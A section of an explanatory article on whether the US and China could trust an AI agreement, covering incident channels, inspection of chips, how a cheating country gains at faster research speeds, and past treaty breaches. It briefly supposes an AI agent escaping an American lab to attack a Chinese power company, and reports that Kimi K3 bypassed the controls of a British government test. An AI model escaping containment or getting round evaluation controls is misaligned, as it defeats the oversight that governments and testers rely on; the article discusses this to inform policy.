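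### Whether either side could trust an agreement

An incident channel doesn't require inspections. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing might not believe it, and Washington might not yet know what had happened. Even so, the call could give both sides time to investigate before they retaliated.

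Limits on AI development would be much harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers or run automated researchers. To tell which, inspectors might need access to the software and records that each government most wants to protect. Trump has said he doesn't want to open American AI to China. China now restricts foreign travel by its leading AI experts, which makes it harder for scientists from the two countries to work out inspection methods together.

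The faster AI research goes, the sooner inspectors would have to catch a country that cheats. Suppose an agreement held both countries to the ordinary human pace of research, and one of them secretly ran a project at ten times that pace. If inspectors took three months to find it, the project would have made 30 months of progress and the honest country three, a gain of 27 months. At twice the human pace, the gain would be only three months. To keep the gain that low at ten times the pace, inspectors would have to find the project within about ten days.

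A secret project would probably have fewer chips than an open one, so its real gain would be smaller. The two countries could also limit the chips in each data centre, which inspectors can count, instead of trying to measure self-improvement directly. But the example shows why governments would find it easier to start inspections before AI research becomes much faster.

Past agreements give both sides reasons to doubt that a new one would hold. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Beijing, for its part, may doubt that American promises last, because in 2018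 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran even though international inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

Supporters of an agreement can answer that neither country would want to cheat if both feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "extinction doctrine", which holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it. If both governments accepted that doctrine, they would see little to gain from breaking a pause.

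The evidence for such fears has grown over the past year. Xi has repeatedly called for human control, Qiushi has published on human survival, and Trump has accepted the idea of joint guardrails. China also has its own example of an AI getting around restrictions. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3 bypassed the controls of a British government test in August.

But neither government has yet given up much because of this fear. China's draft export rules would limit who can receive its largest models but not how powerful those models can become. The White House accord is voluntary, and Trump has ruled out a slowdown. Sarah Kreps, quoted by ABC News, thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too highly as a way to compete.

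Each side also tends to see the other's AI labs as the source of danger. The commentary on Qiushi's website blames American neglect of safety, while Amodei warns that Chinese projects would take risks with alignment that American companies avoid. A government that believes this can sincerely fear losing control of AI and still want only its rival to slow down.
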